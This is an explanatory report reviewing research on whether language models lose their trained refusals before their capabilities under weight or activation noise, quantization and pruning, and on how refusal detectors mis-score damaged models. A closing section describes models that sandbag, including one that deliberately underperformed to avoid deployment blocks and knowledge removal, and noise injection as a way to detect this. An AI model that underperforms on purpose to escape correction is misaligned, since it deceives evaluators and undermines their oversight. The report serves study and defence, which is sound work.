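# Do learned restraints fail before capabilities when a language model is damaged?

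## What it would mean for restraints to fail first

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers train the models behind today's chat assistants in two broad stages. The first gives a model most of its knowledge and skill. The second shapes how it uses them, including by training it to decline some requests it could carry out. Its skills and restraints depend on the same weights, so anything that disturbs the weights can affect both.

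If learned restraints fail before capabilities, an accident or a cost-saving measure could leave a model that still works well but no longer declines harmful requests. Neurologists see a roughly similar pattern in some patients, who lose their inhibitions after brain disease or injury but keep much of their memory and speech.

### From base model to assistant

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pretrain a model on an enormous and varied body of data over weeks or months to produce a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it tends to answer harmful questions just as it does harmless ones.

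Developers then post-train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, they reward the replies they want and penalise the rest. They reward some replies for correct mathematics or working code, and others because human raters judge them helpful and harmless. Most models learn to refuse during post-training, from training data that pairs harmful requests with polite refusals.

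Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and the part of it that concerns safety uses less still. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens (word fragments) in the pretraining of the model's 7-billion-weight version, more than a hundred times the 45 billion in its post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. CoCoNot, one of the safety sets, supplies 10,957 of them, or about half a per cent.

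In this report, a *restraint* is a trained tendency not to do something the model can do, so a model that cannot write working code shows no restraint when it fails to write a malicious program. A *capability* is something the model can do, such as arithmetic, coding, calling software tools or recalling facts.

Models can learn many restraints, such as not repeating private information and not taking drastic steps without permission. Most of the evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests, largely because refusal is easy to measure. Researchers give the model a fixed list of such requests and record the *refusal rate*, the share that it declines. This rate is hard to interpret without also measuring *over-refusal*, the declining of harmless requests, because a model that declines everything scores 100%. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found that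 the undamaged Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, refused 97% of their unsafe prompts and 51% of their harmless ones.

### Noise, rounding and deletion

*Damage* here means any change to a model's weights or internal signals that isn't meant to teach it something. Further training does not count, even when it happens to weaken refusals. The deliberate removal of safeguards is a separate subject.

Most of the experiments damage the model with noise, quantization or pruning. Adding noise means adding random numbers to the weights or to the *activations*, the internal numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. *Quantization* rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, compared with about 65,000 for 16 bits. *Pruning* makes the network smaller by deleting either individual weights that seem to contribute little or whole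 layers.

Random noise is mostly a research tool, though *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists both noise and hardware faults among the generic disturbances that may be enough to degrade safety behaviour. People routinely compress models by quantization and pruning so that they need less memory and run on cheaper machines, and any harm to behaviour is a side effect.

### The two curves

Suppose that someone damages a model in small steps and tests it after each one. Let *d* be the amount of damage (the size of the noise, say, or the share of weights deleted), *R(d)* the score on a test of restraint and *C(d)* the score on a test of capability. Scores on two different tests are not directly comparable, so it helps to divide each by its starting value. The result is the *retention*:

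retention of restraint = *R(d)* / *R(0)*

retention of capability = *C(d)* / *C(0)*

Both curves start at 1. Restraints fail first if the restraint curve falls before the capability curve as *d* grows. The *uninhibited range* is the set of values of *d*, if any exist, at which the model still performs tasks but no longer refuses harmful ones.

Restraint can fall faster than capability without the damage ever producing a working model that lacks restraint. For example, a model could count as working while it keeps at least 80% of its capability, and as having lost its restraint once it keeps less than 20% of that restraint. If capability and restraint only fall as damage increases, the uninhibited range runs from the damage at which restraint drops below 20% to the damage at which capability drops below 80%. If restraint is still at 50% when capability reaches 79%, restraint has fallen further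 and faster, but the range is empty. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a different pair can create or eliminate a narrow range.

At any one level of damage, a model is in one of four states.

| | Restrained | Not restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable** | Performs tasks and refuses harmful requests, as its developers intended | Performs tasks, harmful ones included |
| **Not capable** | Refuses harmful requests but does ordinary tasks badly | Neither refuses nor does anything useful |

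Sample outputs in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) happen to show one model in all four states. Peng, Chen and colleagues shifted the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, along a random direction. At five points they gave it a simple sum about a company's spending and a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. The undamaged model got the sum right and refused the tutorial. After a shift of a quarter of the weights' magnitude, it still got the sum right but began the tutorial. After an equal shift the opposite way, it refused the tutorial but replied that the sum lacked the necessary information. After a shift of half the weights' magnitude in either direction, it produced incoherent text. Two prompts are too few to show how common each state is, but the outputs show that the same amount of damage can leave a model in different states.

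The capable, unrestrained state is the dangerous one, because a harmful request leads to harm only if the model is able to comply and does. A collapsed model cannot comply, and its owner will soon notice the collapse. The incapable but restrained state is mostly a nuisance to users. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, calls a compressed model a "hidden danger" if its quality scores stay within 2 percentage points of the original's while its refusal rate drops by at least 10. Kadadekar argues that cases in which quality and safety collapse together are easier to deal with, because an ordinary quality check catches them.

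### Correcting for guesses

Retention misleads when guessing earns points. On a test with four options per question, a model that has lost everything still scores about 25%, so its retention never comes near zero. Dhoka and colleagues therefore also report a *chance-corrected retention*:

chance-corrected retention = (score − chance) / (undamaged score − chance)

This equals 1 for the undamaged model and 0 for one that only guesses.

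Correcting for guessing can change whether restraint or capability appears to fail first. In an invented example, a model scores 65% on a four-option knowledge test and refuses 90% of harmful requests. After damage, it scores 39% and refuses 45%. Its raw retention is 39/65 = 0.60 for knowledge and 45/90 = 0.50 for refusal, so restraint seems to have suffered more. But random guessing would score 25% on the knowledge test on average. Subtracting that from both scores gives a corrected knowledge retention of (39 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.35. Refusal has no such floor in this example, so its retention stays at 0.50, and capability now appears to have failed first.

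The distortion can also run the other way and make restraints look more durable than they are. The safety score that Dhoka and colleagues use averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.5. Their instruction-following test has no such floor. When they removed two of the sixteen layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept 0.75 of its safety score and 0.43 of its instruction-following score. After correction for the floor, the figures are 0.39 and 0.43. The order also reverses in two of the other three models they pruned. In all three cases the corrected gap is 0.04 or less, and the test sets leave an uncertainty of about 0.1 either way, so the results are best read as ties. The correction makes a larger difference on the knowledge test for the pruned Llama, where a raw retention of 0.76 becomes −0.05,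 meaning that the model was guessing.

### The scoring trap

A plain refusal rate has a different weakness. Many experiments detect refusals by searching the answer for stock phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", and count every answer without one as unsafe. This works tolerably for an intact model but can fail badly for a damaged one, because a model that produces only gibberish does not write "Sorry" either. The test then counts complete collapse as a loss of restraint, and the results can show an uninhibited range where the model is unable to do anything at all. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the output "####" as an example of noise that phrase matching counts as a successful attack.

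The risk depends on *harmful compliance*, meaning a coherent answer that does what a harmful request asks. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to grade answers for coherence as well as refusal. The undamaged model, LLaVA (which takes images as well as text), refused 39% of harmful inputs and complied with 61%. After the heaviest pruning they tried, it genuinely refused 22%, gave incoherent output for another 22% and complied with 56%. Counting everything except a genuine refusal as unsafe would show a rise from 61% to 78%, even though harmful compliance fell from 61% to 56%.

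A phrase detector can also count a response as a refusal when it isn't one. Peng and colleagues noticed that a base model with no safety training seemed to refuse some requests. The model was repeating the instructions placed ahead of the conversation, and their wording matched the detector's refusal phrases.

Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an intact model to answer requests it would normally refuse, found the same flaw earlier. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that automated scoring based mainly on whether the model refused greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared scoring methods across three models. Phrase matching counted 68% of cases as successes on average, while a language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answers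 were counted 27%. Phrase matching can still provide usable evidence about damage if experimenters also check the damaged model's fluency or capability, so that readers can see where the model stopped working.

### Learned last, or easy to do

One intuition is that restraints would fail first because a model learns them last and only shallowly. This draws on the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly brings that knowledge to the surface. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the idea precise using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the pretrained model. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, is enough for strong performance. If refusal is an equally small addition to the weights, modest damage might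 remove it and leave most of the model's knowledge intact.

This argument has gaps. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the claim that refusal depends on little information is an extrapolation. A small amount of information is also not necessarily fragile, since a network could store it many times over. And restraint is not always what a model learns last. In the 32-billion-weight instruct version described in *Olmo 3*, the safety score was already 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning. During later training it fell to 89.5, while the score on a standard mathematics test rose from 74.4 to 93.4. If what a model learns later is easier to lose, some of that mathematical ability should be as fragile as the refusals. Developers can also do safety training earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) places it before fine-tuning and tests whether its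 effects survive later fine-tuning with no safety examples.

The rival intuition is that refusal survives damage because it is easy. To refuse, a model roughly has to recognize that the request is harmful and then produce a stock sentence. Hard skills take many steps, each of which has to go right. If a damaged model gets each step of a calculation right 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, it completes a twenty-step calculation only 36% of the time (0.95^20). On this view, noise or rounding should ruin mathematics and programming well before refusal.

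The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because a model has many capabilities and they can fail at different times. A damaged model could lose the ability to do long calculations first, then the tendency to refuse, and finally the fluent recall of facts. Restraint would then have outlasted calculation but failed before recall. The model would have an uninhibited range, a span of damage in which it no longer refuses but can still do any harm that needs only recall. Whether experimenters find that restraint fails first therefore depends partly on which capability they test.

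## Random noise in the weights and activations

Noise is the simplest kind of damage to study, because the experimenter chooses only the average size of the random numbers. Rounding and pruning follow rules that may happen to damage one function more than another. Noise is not directed at any particular function, so if refusal fails before capabilities under noise, the cause probably lies in how the network stores refusal. Noise can also reveal abilities that a model withholds, but that is a separate question.

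### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues were the first to map how refusal responds to noise in the weights. They drew a random direction, which is a list of random numbers as long as the list of weights, and moved the model along it in small steps, forwards and backwards. If θ stands for the original weights and *d* for the random direction, the damaged weights are θ + α*d*, where α sets the size of the shift. Before using the direction, they rescaled it separately for each layer *i*:

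rescaled *dᵢ* = (*dᵢ* / ‖*dᵢ*‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

The double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After rescaling, α = 0.1 moves each layer's weights by a tenth of their length. Without this step, noise that barely affects a layer with large weights could badly damage one with small weights, and the curves for different models would not be comparable.

They damaged four open chat models this way: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. At each step, the damaged model answered the first 80 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and a phrase detector counted the refusals. Before the damage, all four models refused nearly everything. On the full list of 520 requests, the share they didn't refuse ranged from 0.2% for Llama 2 to 2.5% for Vicuna.

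Small shifts changed almost nothing, but beyond a certain size, refusal collapsed nearly all at once. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the *safety basin*, because a plot of unsafe answers against the size of the shift has a level floor and steep walls. They found the same shape in all four models, though its width and depth varied, and found it again with a second set of harmful requests.

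Capability seemed to behave differently from safety. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. The scores changed gradually as the shift grew, with no sudden drop. In two of the subjects, the best score came at a shift of 0.15 or 0.2 rather than at zero. Random damage is unlikely to make a model better at a subject, so these peaks probably arose because the tests were short enough for a few lucky answers to move the score. The researchers concluded from the contrast between the curves that the basin shape is unique to safety.

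If that were right, people who compress or store models would get no early warning of a safety failure. A model could pass every safety test after mild damage and fail them all after slightly more, while its other scores fell too slowly to cause concern.

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. Let *S*(α) be the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not refuse after a shift of α. VISAGE is the average of 100 − *S*(α) over shifts between −0.5 and 0.5, leaving out any shift at which *S* reaches 100. Because it leaves out those shifts, the score mainly measures the basin's depth and depends little on its width. A model that refused everything up to a shift of 0.1 and nothing beyond it would get the maximum score of 100. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna between 73 and 77, but those figures alone do not show that Llama 2 tolerates more damage.

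Llama 2's 13-billion-weight version has a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, can matter even more. An early Mistral 7B scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 with none. Giving it Llama 2's safety-focused prompt raised the score to 85.7, but the same prompt lowered a later Mistral version's score from 82.0 to 73.7. How well refusal withstands noise therefore depends partly on the system prompt, and two laboratories could damage the same weights equally and get different results if they used different prompts.

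Ordinary further training also reduces a model's safety margin against random weight changes. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured VISAGE along 100 random directions before and after fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from a harmless instruction dataset. The score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Many people fine-tune a model before compressing it, so the model they compress may have a smaller safety margin than the one its developer tested.

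Noise can also make a model refuse more. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from one Vicuna model, some versions with slightly shifted weights refused more harmful requests than the original did. Jailbreak prompts that others had tailored to the exact weights of the original models often stopped working after a small shift. This is consistent with the idea that such prompts can be more fragile than the restraints they defeat. The evidence for Llama 2 is limited, since only six such prompts were available and four of them worked on the undamaged model.

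### What lies outside the basin

The steep drop is in the number of refusal phrases, so it could mark either the point where the model stops refusing or the point where its output stops making sense.

Peng and colleagues ran two checks. First, they measured the damaged model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text, on 80 ordinary prompts. A low value suggests that the model still handles language normally. Llama 2's perplexity stayed low until the shift passed about 0.4 in either direction, and refusal had already failed by then. Second, they replaced the phrase detector with Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe, and found a basin of similar shape.

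The second check uses Llama Guard 2, which may be unable to tell a model that complies with harmful requests from one that produces nonsense. Its successor, Llama Guard 3, had this problem in *Aligned but Fragile*. The paper includes a version of Qwen2-7B that heavy rounding had wrecked, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to more than 3,200. Llama Guard 3 flagged 72% of this model's answers, and a phrase detector scored all of them as successful attacks. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, looks for answers that actually carry out the request, and it found none.

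The perplexity result is better evidence that the basin has a real edge. It doesn't show what the model can do just beyond that edge, because writing fluent text requires much less of a model than reasoning correctly.

The five sample outputs from Llama 2 described earlier are useful here, though few. They all come from a single random direction. At α = −0.25 the model did the sum but began the virus tutorial, and at α = +0.25 it refused the tutorial but failed the sum.

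With one sign of the noise added to the original weights, restraint failed before arithmetic, and with the opposite sign the order reversed. Either result could be a fluke of wording, but together they suggest that the order of failure may not be a fixed property of a model.

The compliant answer also shows how loosely the word "unsafe" can be used. After agreeing to write the tutorial, the damaged model first advised the reader to identify the needs of the people they were trying to help. This is fluent and not a refusal, but it reads like the opening of a guide to something else. A phrase detector counts it as a full success for the attacker, though whether it was harmful compliance depends on the text that followed.

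### A basin for every skill

Peng and colleagues tested capability on only one model and three exam subjects. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with more skills and reached a different conclusion. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. They measured basic ability with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K (school word problems), coding with HumanEval (short programming tasks) and safety with AdvBench.

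They used a slightly different kind of noise from the earlier one, adding an independent random number to every weight, with the same standard deviation throughout the network and no rescaling by layer. They also stretched each curve so that its best score became 0 and its worst became 1, which removes most of the distortion caused by guessing.

Every skill had a basin, a range of noise within which its score hardly changed and outside which it collapsed. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the basic-ability basin, while the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the basic-ability basin.

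The order of failure differs between models. As noise increases, Llama and Qwen lose coding ability first, and refusal lasts about as long as general knowledge. Mistral stops refusing while its general knowledge is still intact, so there would be a range of noise in which it could help with any harm that requires only knowledge. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences in basin width to the model and the details of its training. They also note that basins tend to be wider on easier tests.

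There is another reason to doubt that noise specifically removes restraint in Llama and Qwen. If refusal and basic knowledge fail at about the same level of noise, the simplest explanation is that the model's abilities are collapsing in general, which isn't evidence that it is willing to help with harm.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more mixed than the summary suggests. The safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to a noise level of 0.001 (the standard deviation of the random numbers added to the weights), while the mathematics and basic scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. The safety score therefore began to change slightly before the other two. The gap is one step between the noise levels that Chen and colleagues tried, and a score can begin to change at a much lower noise level than the one at which it collapses.

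The coding score declined gradually before it collapsed. It fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.86 at a noise level of 0.0015, 0.80 at 0.003 and 0.74 at 0.004. It then dropped to 0.45 at 0.005, 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. A test at 0.004 alone would have shown a loss of about a sixth of the score, with little sign that 50% more noise would reduce it to zero.

Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found that basins grow with model size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no real basin and declined smoothly from the start. The 32-billion-weight model's basins were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight model. Because the basins grew for all four skills, size clearly affects how much noise a model withstands, but it is less clear how size affects the order of failure. Most noise experiments use models of 7 or 8 billion weights, and the largest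 commercial models may tolerate considerably more noise.

Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the basin by changing one step of ordinary training. Normally, a program measures the model's error on some text, works out how each weight should change to reduce it, and makes those changes. In the modified version, the program first makes a copy of the weights with random noise added. It uses the noisy copy to measure the error and work out the changes, then applies them to the clean weights. Over many steps, this pushes the model towards weights that still work well when altered slightly.

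A very small model, with 127 million weights, trained from scratch with noise had a slightly higher prediction error than a conventionally trained twin when no noise was added, at 3.11 against 3.05. With noise of 0.02 added to the weights, the twin's error rose to 3.68 and the noise-trained model's to only 3.19. With noise of 0.035, the twin's error was 7.41 and the noise-trained model's was 3.52. Training with noise made the model much less sensitive to noise in its weights, but the experiment measured only how well it predicts text, and a model of that size has no refusals to protect.

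A wide basin for random noise promises little about other kinds of damage. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction in which to move the weights and found that the smallest shift they plotted along it destroyed every skill. Their theory shows how large the difference can be. Take any test scored from 0 to 1, and average a model's score over many random draws of noise with standard deviation σ. If some other change then moves the weights by a distance *L*, this averaged score can fall by at most

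*L* / (σ√(2π))

With σ = 0.003, the formula allows for a total loss once an arbitrary shift in the weights reaches length *L* = 0.0075. Random noise of the same σ moves a model with 7 billion weights by a distance of about 251 (0.003 × √7,000,000,000), which is about 33,000 times as far. Qwen2.5-7B can keep most of its behaviour after a random shift of that length. Rounding and pruning fall somewhere between random noise and the worst case, because the changes they make depend on the weights, so each needs its own experiments.

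### Written answers and likelihoods

Capability declined gradually in Peng and colleagues' study but dropped sharply in Chen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. A multiple-choice exam can be scored by checking the answer the model writes or by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Chen and colleagues scored written answers. They say that Peng and colleagues used likelihoods, which they would expect to produce a smooth curve. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, its curve became smooth too.

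Suppose a model always writes the most probable word, and it gives the right word a probability of 0.9 and the next most probable word 0.05. Noise that changes these to 0.6 and 0.3 cuts the likelihood of the right word by a third, but the model still writes it. With more noise, the second word becomes more probable and the answer changes. A test that scores only written answers would therefore show no change and then a sudden drop, even though the likelihoods had been shifting throughout.

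This cannot be the entire explanation. Picking the most likely of four options also involves a threshold, so scores on an exam marked that way should stay somewhat flat too. A written answer also differs because it needs many words in a row to come out well, and one bad word can derail the rest. Chen and colleagues think the basins reflect more than a threshold. Inside them, a damaged model often phrased its answer differently and still got it right, which would not happen if the noise were too weak to change any word.

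Badkur and Dak provide the most direct evidence that the scoring method matters. In a 2026 preprint, they added noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including to one component at a time. Damage to different components appeared to impair some skills and spare others, a pattern called dissociation, but much of the difference came from testing the skills in different ways. With heavy noise in one component of layer 29, the model kept 47.4% of its MMLU score when its answers were scored by likelihood, but only 4.4% when it had to write them. The scorer could not extract an answer from 93.1% of the written responses.

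Even the 47.4% may overstate how much ability the model kept. A model that starts at 70% on a four-option exam and ends up guessing still keeps 36% of its score (25/70), so most of what likelihood scoring seemed to find intact could have been luck. The written score can understate ability, since a model might know the answer but fail to put it in the expected form. It is still more relevant to risk, because a model that cannot write a readable answer to an exam question is unlikely to write a usable answer to a harmful one.

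The dispute matters for the question of order because tests of refusal nearly always use written answers. If an experimenter compares written refusals with likelihood-scored knowledge, only the refusal curve will show a sudden drop. Restraint will then seem to fail first, and an uninhibited range will appear, even if the model can no longer write anything sensible. Chen and colleagues have the better case on this point. The pattern of stability followed by abrupt failure is not specific to safety, and the contrast that Peng and colleagues drew between safety and capability owes much to how they measured capability. Their finding that refusal holds up under small random shifts and fails abruptly under larger ones still stands.

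### One draw of noise and the next

Badkur and Dak also compared how much of its original score a model kept on different written tests after they added noise scaled separately to each block of weights. At a noise level of 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, and 45.1% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. If a refusal score had fallen to 60% of its starting value at that noise level, it would have declined more than instruction following but less than mathematics.

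They repeated the experiment with different seeds, the numbers that determine which random noise the computer generates, and refusal varied much more between seeds than capabilities did. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 67.6% for refusal and below 13% for capabilities. If the average refusal rate were 50%, the standard deviation would be about 34 percentage points. Depending on the seed, a model one standard deviation from the average could then refuse 16% or 84% of harmful requests.

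This seems to clash with Chen and colleagues, who report that different random directions gave nearly identical results and plotted only one direction for each model. To support this, they ran a statistical test of Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench with 100,000 samples and concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged. At twice the noise, that lower bound dropped to 65%. The paper gives the basin size used in its safety guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the noise levels attached to them.

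The two findings can both be true. Well inside the basin, every draw leaves refusal intact, so the spread is close to zero. Near the edge, some draws push the model out of the basin and others don't. Refusal drops sharply at the edge, so the models pushed out refuse almost nothing while the rest refuse almost everything, and the spread becomes very large. The Llama 2 outputs fit this account, with the model past the edge at −0.25 and apparently still inside it at +0.25. On this reading, refusal varies widely because the models were tested near the edge. A capability that declines more gradually would vary less at the same level of noise.

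The coefficient of variation somewhat exaggerates the effect, because it divides by the average refusal rate, which heavy damage makes small. Even so, a single noisy copy of a model cannot show whether restraint fails first, and an average over many copies can hide the answer too. If half of the copies refuse everything and half refuse nothing, the mean refusal rate is 50%, although no copy has that rate. Peng and colleagues found that the average over three directions came close to the average over eight, but they were averaging VISAGE, which is itself an average over all the shifts along a direction and so hides where each edge lies.

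When damage is accidental, the variation in refusal between equally damaged copies is itself a risk. A developer might test one copy, find that it refuses reliably, and conclude that this amount of damage is harmless, even though another copy with the same amount would refuse almost nothing.

### Noise in the activations

Noise in the weights changes the stored model, while noise in the activations disturbs only the signals passing through it. Faulty or imprecise hardware could cause either.

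*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) makes the best-known claim about this kind of noise. It reports that the noise raised harmful output by as much as 27% while reasoning stayed largely intact. That would be a clear case of restraint failing before capability, so the finding about reasoning is worth testing.

*Aligned but Fragile* reports both safety and capability for the same noisy models, so the two can be compared directly. The researchers added noise to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in proportion to the standard deviation of the activations, so a level of 0.10 means that the noise had a tenth of that standard deviation. In separate runs, they added noise to the weights. They measured capability as average accuracy over eleven standard tests and scored the replies to harmful requests with several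 judges. The table gives results from two of these judges: the HarmBench classifier, which looks for answers that carry out the request, and a detector of refusal phrases.

| Damage to Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Harmful compliance | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
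| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, lightest | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, heaviest | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 56.0% |

With the lightest activation noise, accuracy fell by about 3 points and harmful compliance rose by 3.5. That model can fairly be called "largely intact", but the rise in harmful compliance is small. At a noise level of 0.10, harmful compliance had more than doubled, but accuracy had also fallen by 11 points.

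The noisy Llama's average score fell from 67.8% to 56.9%, which understates the loss because these tests give credit for guessing. The damaged Qwen2-7B, which could no longer produce language, still averaged 31.3% on the same kind of tests, so that figure is a reasonable estimate of the score from guessing alone. After subtracting it, the noisy Llama kept (56.9 − 31.3)/(67.8 − 31.3) = 0.70 of its capability. Its refusal rate, measured by counting phrases, fell from 86.7% to 68.5%, a retention of 0.79, so it lost a little more capability than restraint. Without the correction for guessing, capability retention would be 0.84, and restraint would show the larger loss. Neither calculation shows restraint collapsing while capability stays intact.

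At the heaviest noise level, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 31.5% to 56.0%, while harmful compliance, as measured by the classifier, fell from 25.7% to 23.3%. The additional non-refusals evidently did not give successful help with harm, and were probably evasive, muddled or partly nonsensical. Counting refusal phrases alone would therefore make the model look far more dangerous at this level, even though the classifier found no further increase in harmful compliance.

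In Qwen2-7B, a less cautious model, both kinds of noise harmed usefulness more than restraint. The undamaged model complied with 29.7% of the harmful requests. Activation noise of 0.15 raised harmful compliance only to 33.9%, but cut accuracy from 68.4% to 57.0%. Weight noise at level 2 lowered harmful compliance to 24.9%, although the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 33.3% to 39.9%.

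These results make it doubtful that a large rise in harmful output usually comes with little loss of ability, especially if multi-step reasoning is more fragile than the average exam question, as the GSM8K result under weight noise suggests. The results do not refute Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, whose claim concerns step-by-step reasoning in other experiments. To settle the question, an experimenter would need to measure written reasoning and genuine harmful compliance in the same model, at the same noise level, over many seeds.

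A random disturbance of the activations can matter without varying over time. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) reports that steering a model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states, can raise the probability of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13% even when the vector's direction is random.

*Aligned but Fragile* also tests whether training can make refusal more tolerant of noise, starting with 100 more steps of ordinary safety training for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Harmful compliance fell from 10.7% to 6.7% without noise, and from 25.7% to 21.1% with activation noise of 0.10. The noise therefore raised harmful compliance by 15.0 points before the extra training and by 14.4 points after it, so the training barely reduced the model's sensitivity to noise.

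They then added ten steps of a method that, like Chen and colleagues' method, evaluates the model with randomly shifted weights. It tests a random shift and its opposite, moves the weights in the direction that performs better, and concentrates on the layers where noise harms safety most. At the same level of activation noise, harmful compliance fell to 19.9%, and the increase caused by the noise shrank to 12.9 points. Accuracy barely changed. The improvement is modest, but ten steps is very little training, and training on noisy weights also helped against noise in the activations.

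## Noise that brings back a withheld ability

Some models *sandbag*, meaning they score below their real ability on a test, either because a developer arranged it or because the model responds to an incentive. Evaluators worry about sandbagging because companies and governments use test scores to judge how dangerous a model is. It also offers a way to study whether restraint fails before capability without harmful requests or refusal detectors, because both affect the same score on an ordinary test.

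Experimenters make models sandbag in two main ways. They can instruct a model to do badly, or they can *password-lock* it, which means fine-tuning it to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Only the lock is a restraint that the model learned in training. In both cases, experimenters can measure the hidden ability directly by changing the prompt or supplying the password.

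### Searching for noise that helps

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, asked whether noise would stop a model from underperforming before it damaged the model's ability. The final version, published at NeurIPS 2025, covers eight models with about 4 billion to 120 billion weights.

They added the same kind of noise to the weights as Chen and colleagues, raising its standard deviation, σ, from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Beyond 0.01 the models became incoherent. They repeated the sweep with five seeds and tested every noisy copy. For the password-locked models and the largest model, they added the noise through small add-on matrices, which was faster. They summarized each sweep by an *improvement ratio*:

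improvement ratio = best score of any noisy copy / score without noise

This uses the best of about 500 copies, so chance alone can raise it slightly above 1. The same models, asked to do their best or given the password, serve as the control.

The control models got worse as the noise grew, and their average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. The sandbagging models often improved before they collapsed, and their ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.29, all above the highest control ratio. The table shows a selection of the results. ARC is a set of school science questions, and WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

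| Model | Source of underperformance | Test | Control ratio | Sandbagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompt | GSM8K | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3-medium | Prompt | ARC | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Password lock | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
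| Mistral Large | Incentive | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The Mistral Large case is the most realistic. The system prompt told the model to do its best, and nobody told it to underperform. But before each question it read a note in which a developer warned that a score above 5% in arithmetic would block its deployment and trigger training to remove the knowledge. The model solved 66.6% of 30 problems and often wrote in its reasoning that it needed to stay under the threshold. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and did not mention the incentive. Luck is a poor explanation, since a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million.

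Recovery depends on the particular random noise added. Tice and colleagues estimate that a sweep with a single seed has an 82% chance of beating the best control result, but only 58% on GSM8K. A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 350 GSM8K questions with ten seeds and five noise levels. Only some seeds brought the ability back. Sometimes a little noise made the sandbagging model worse, but more of the same noise made it better.

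The replication also found that the model underperformed mostly by skipping the reasoning and guessing, and that its accuracy closely tracked how often it did this. Noise could restore the ability just by changing how the answer began.

### Why a rising score is stronger evidence

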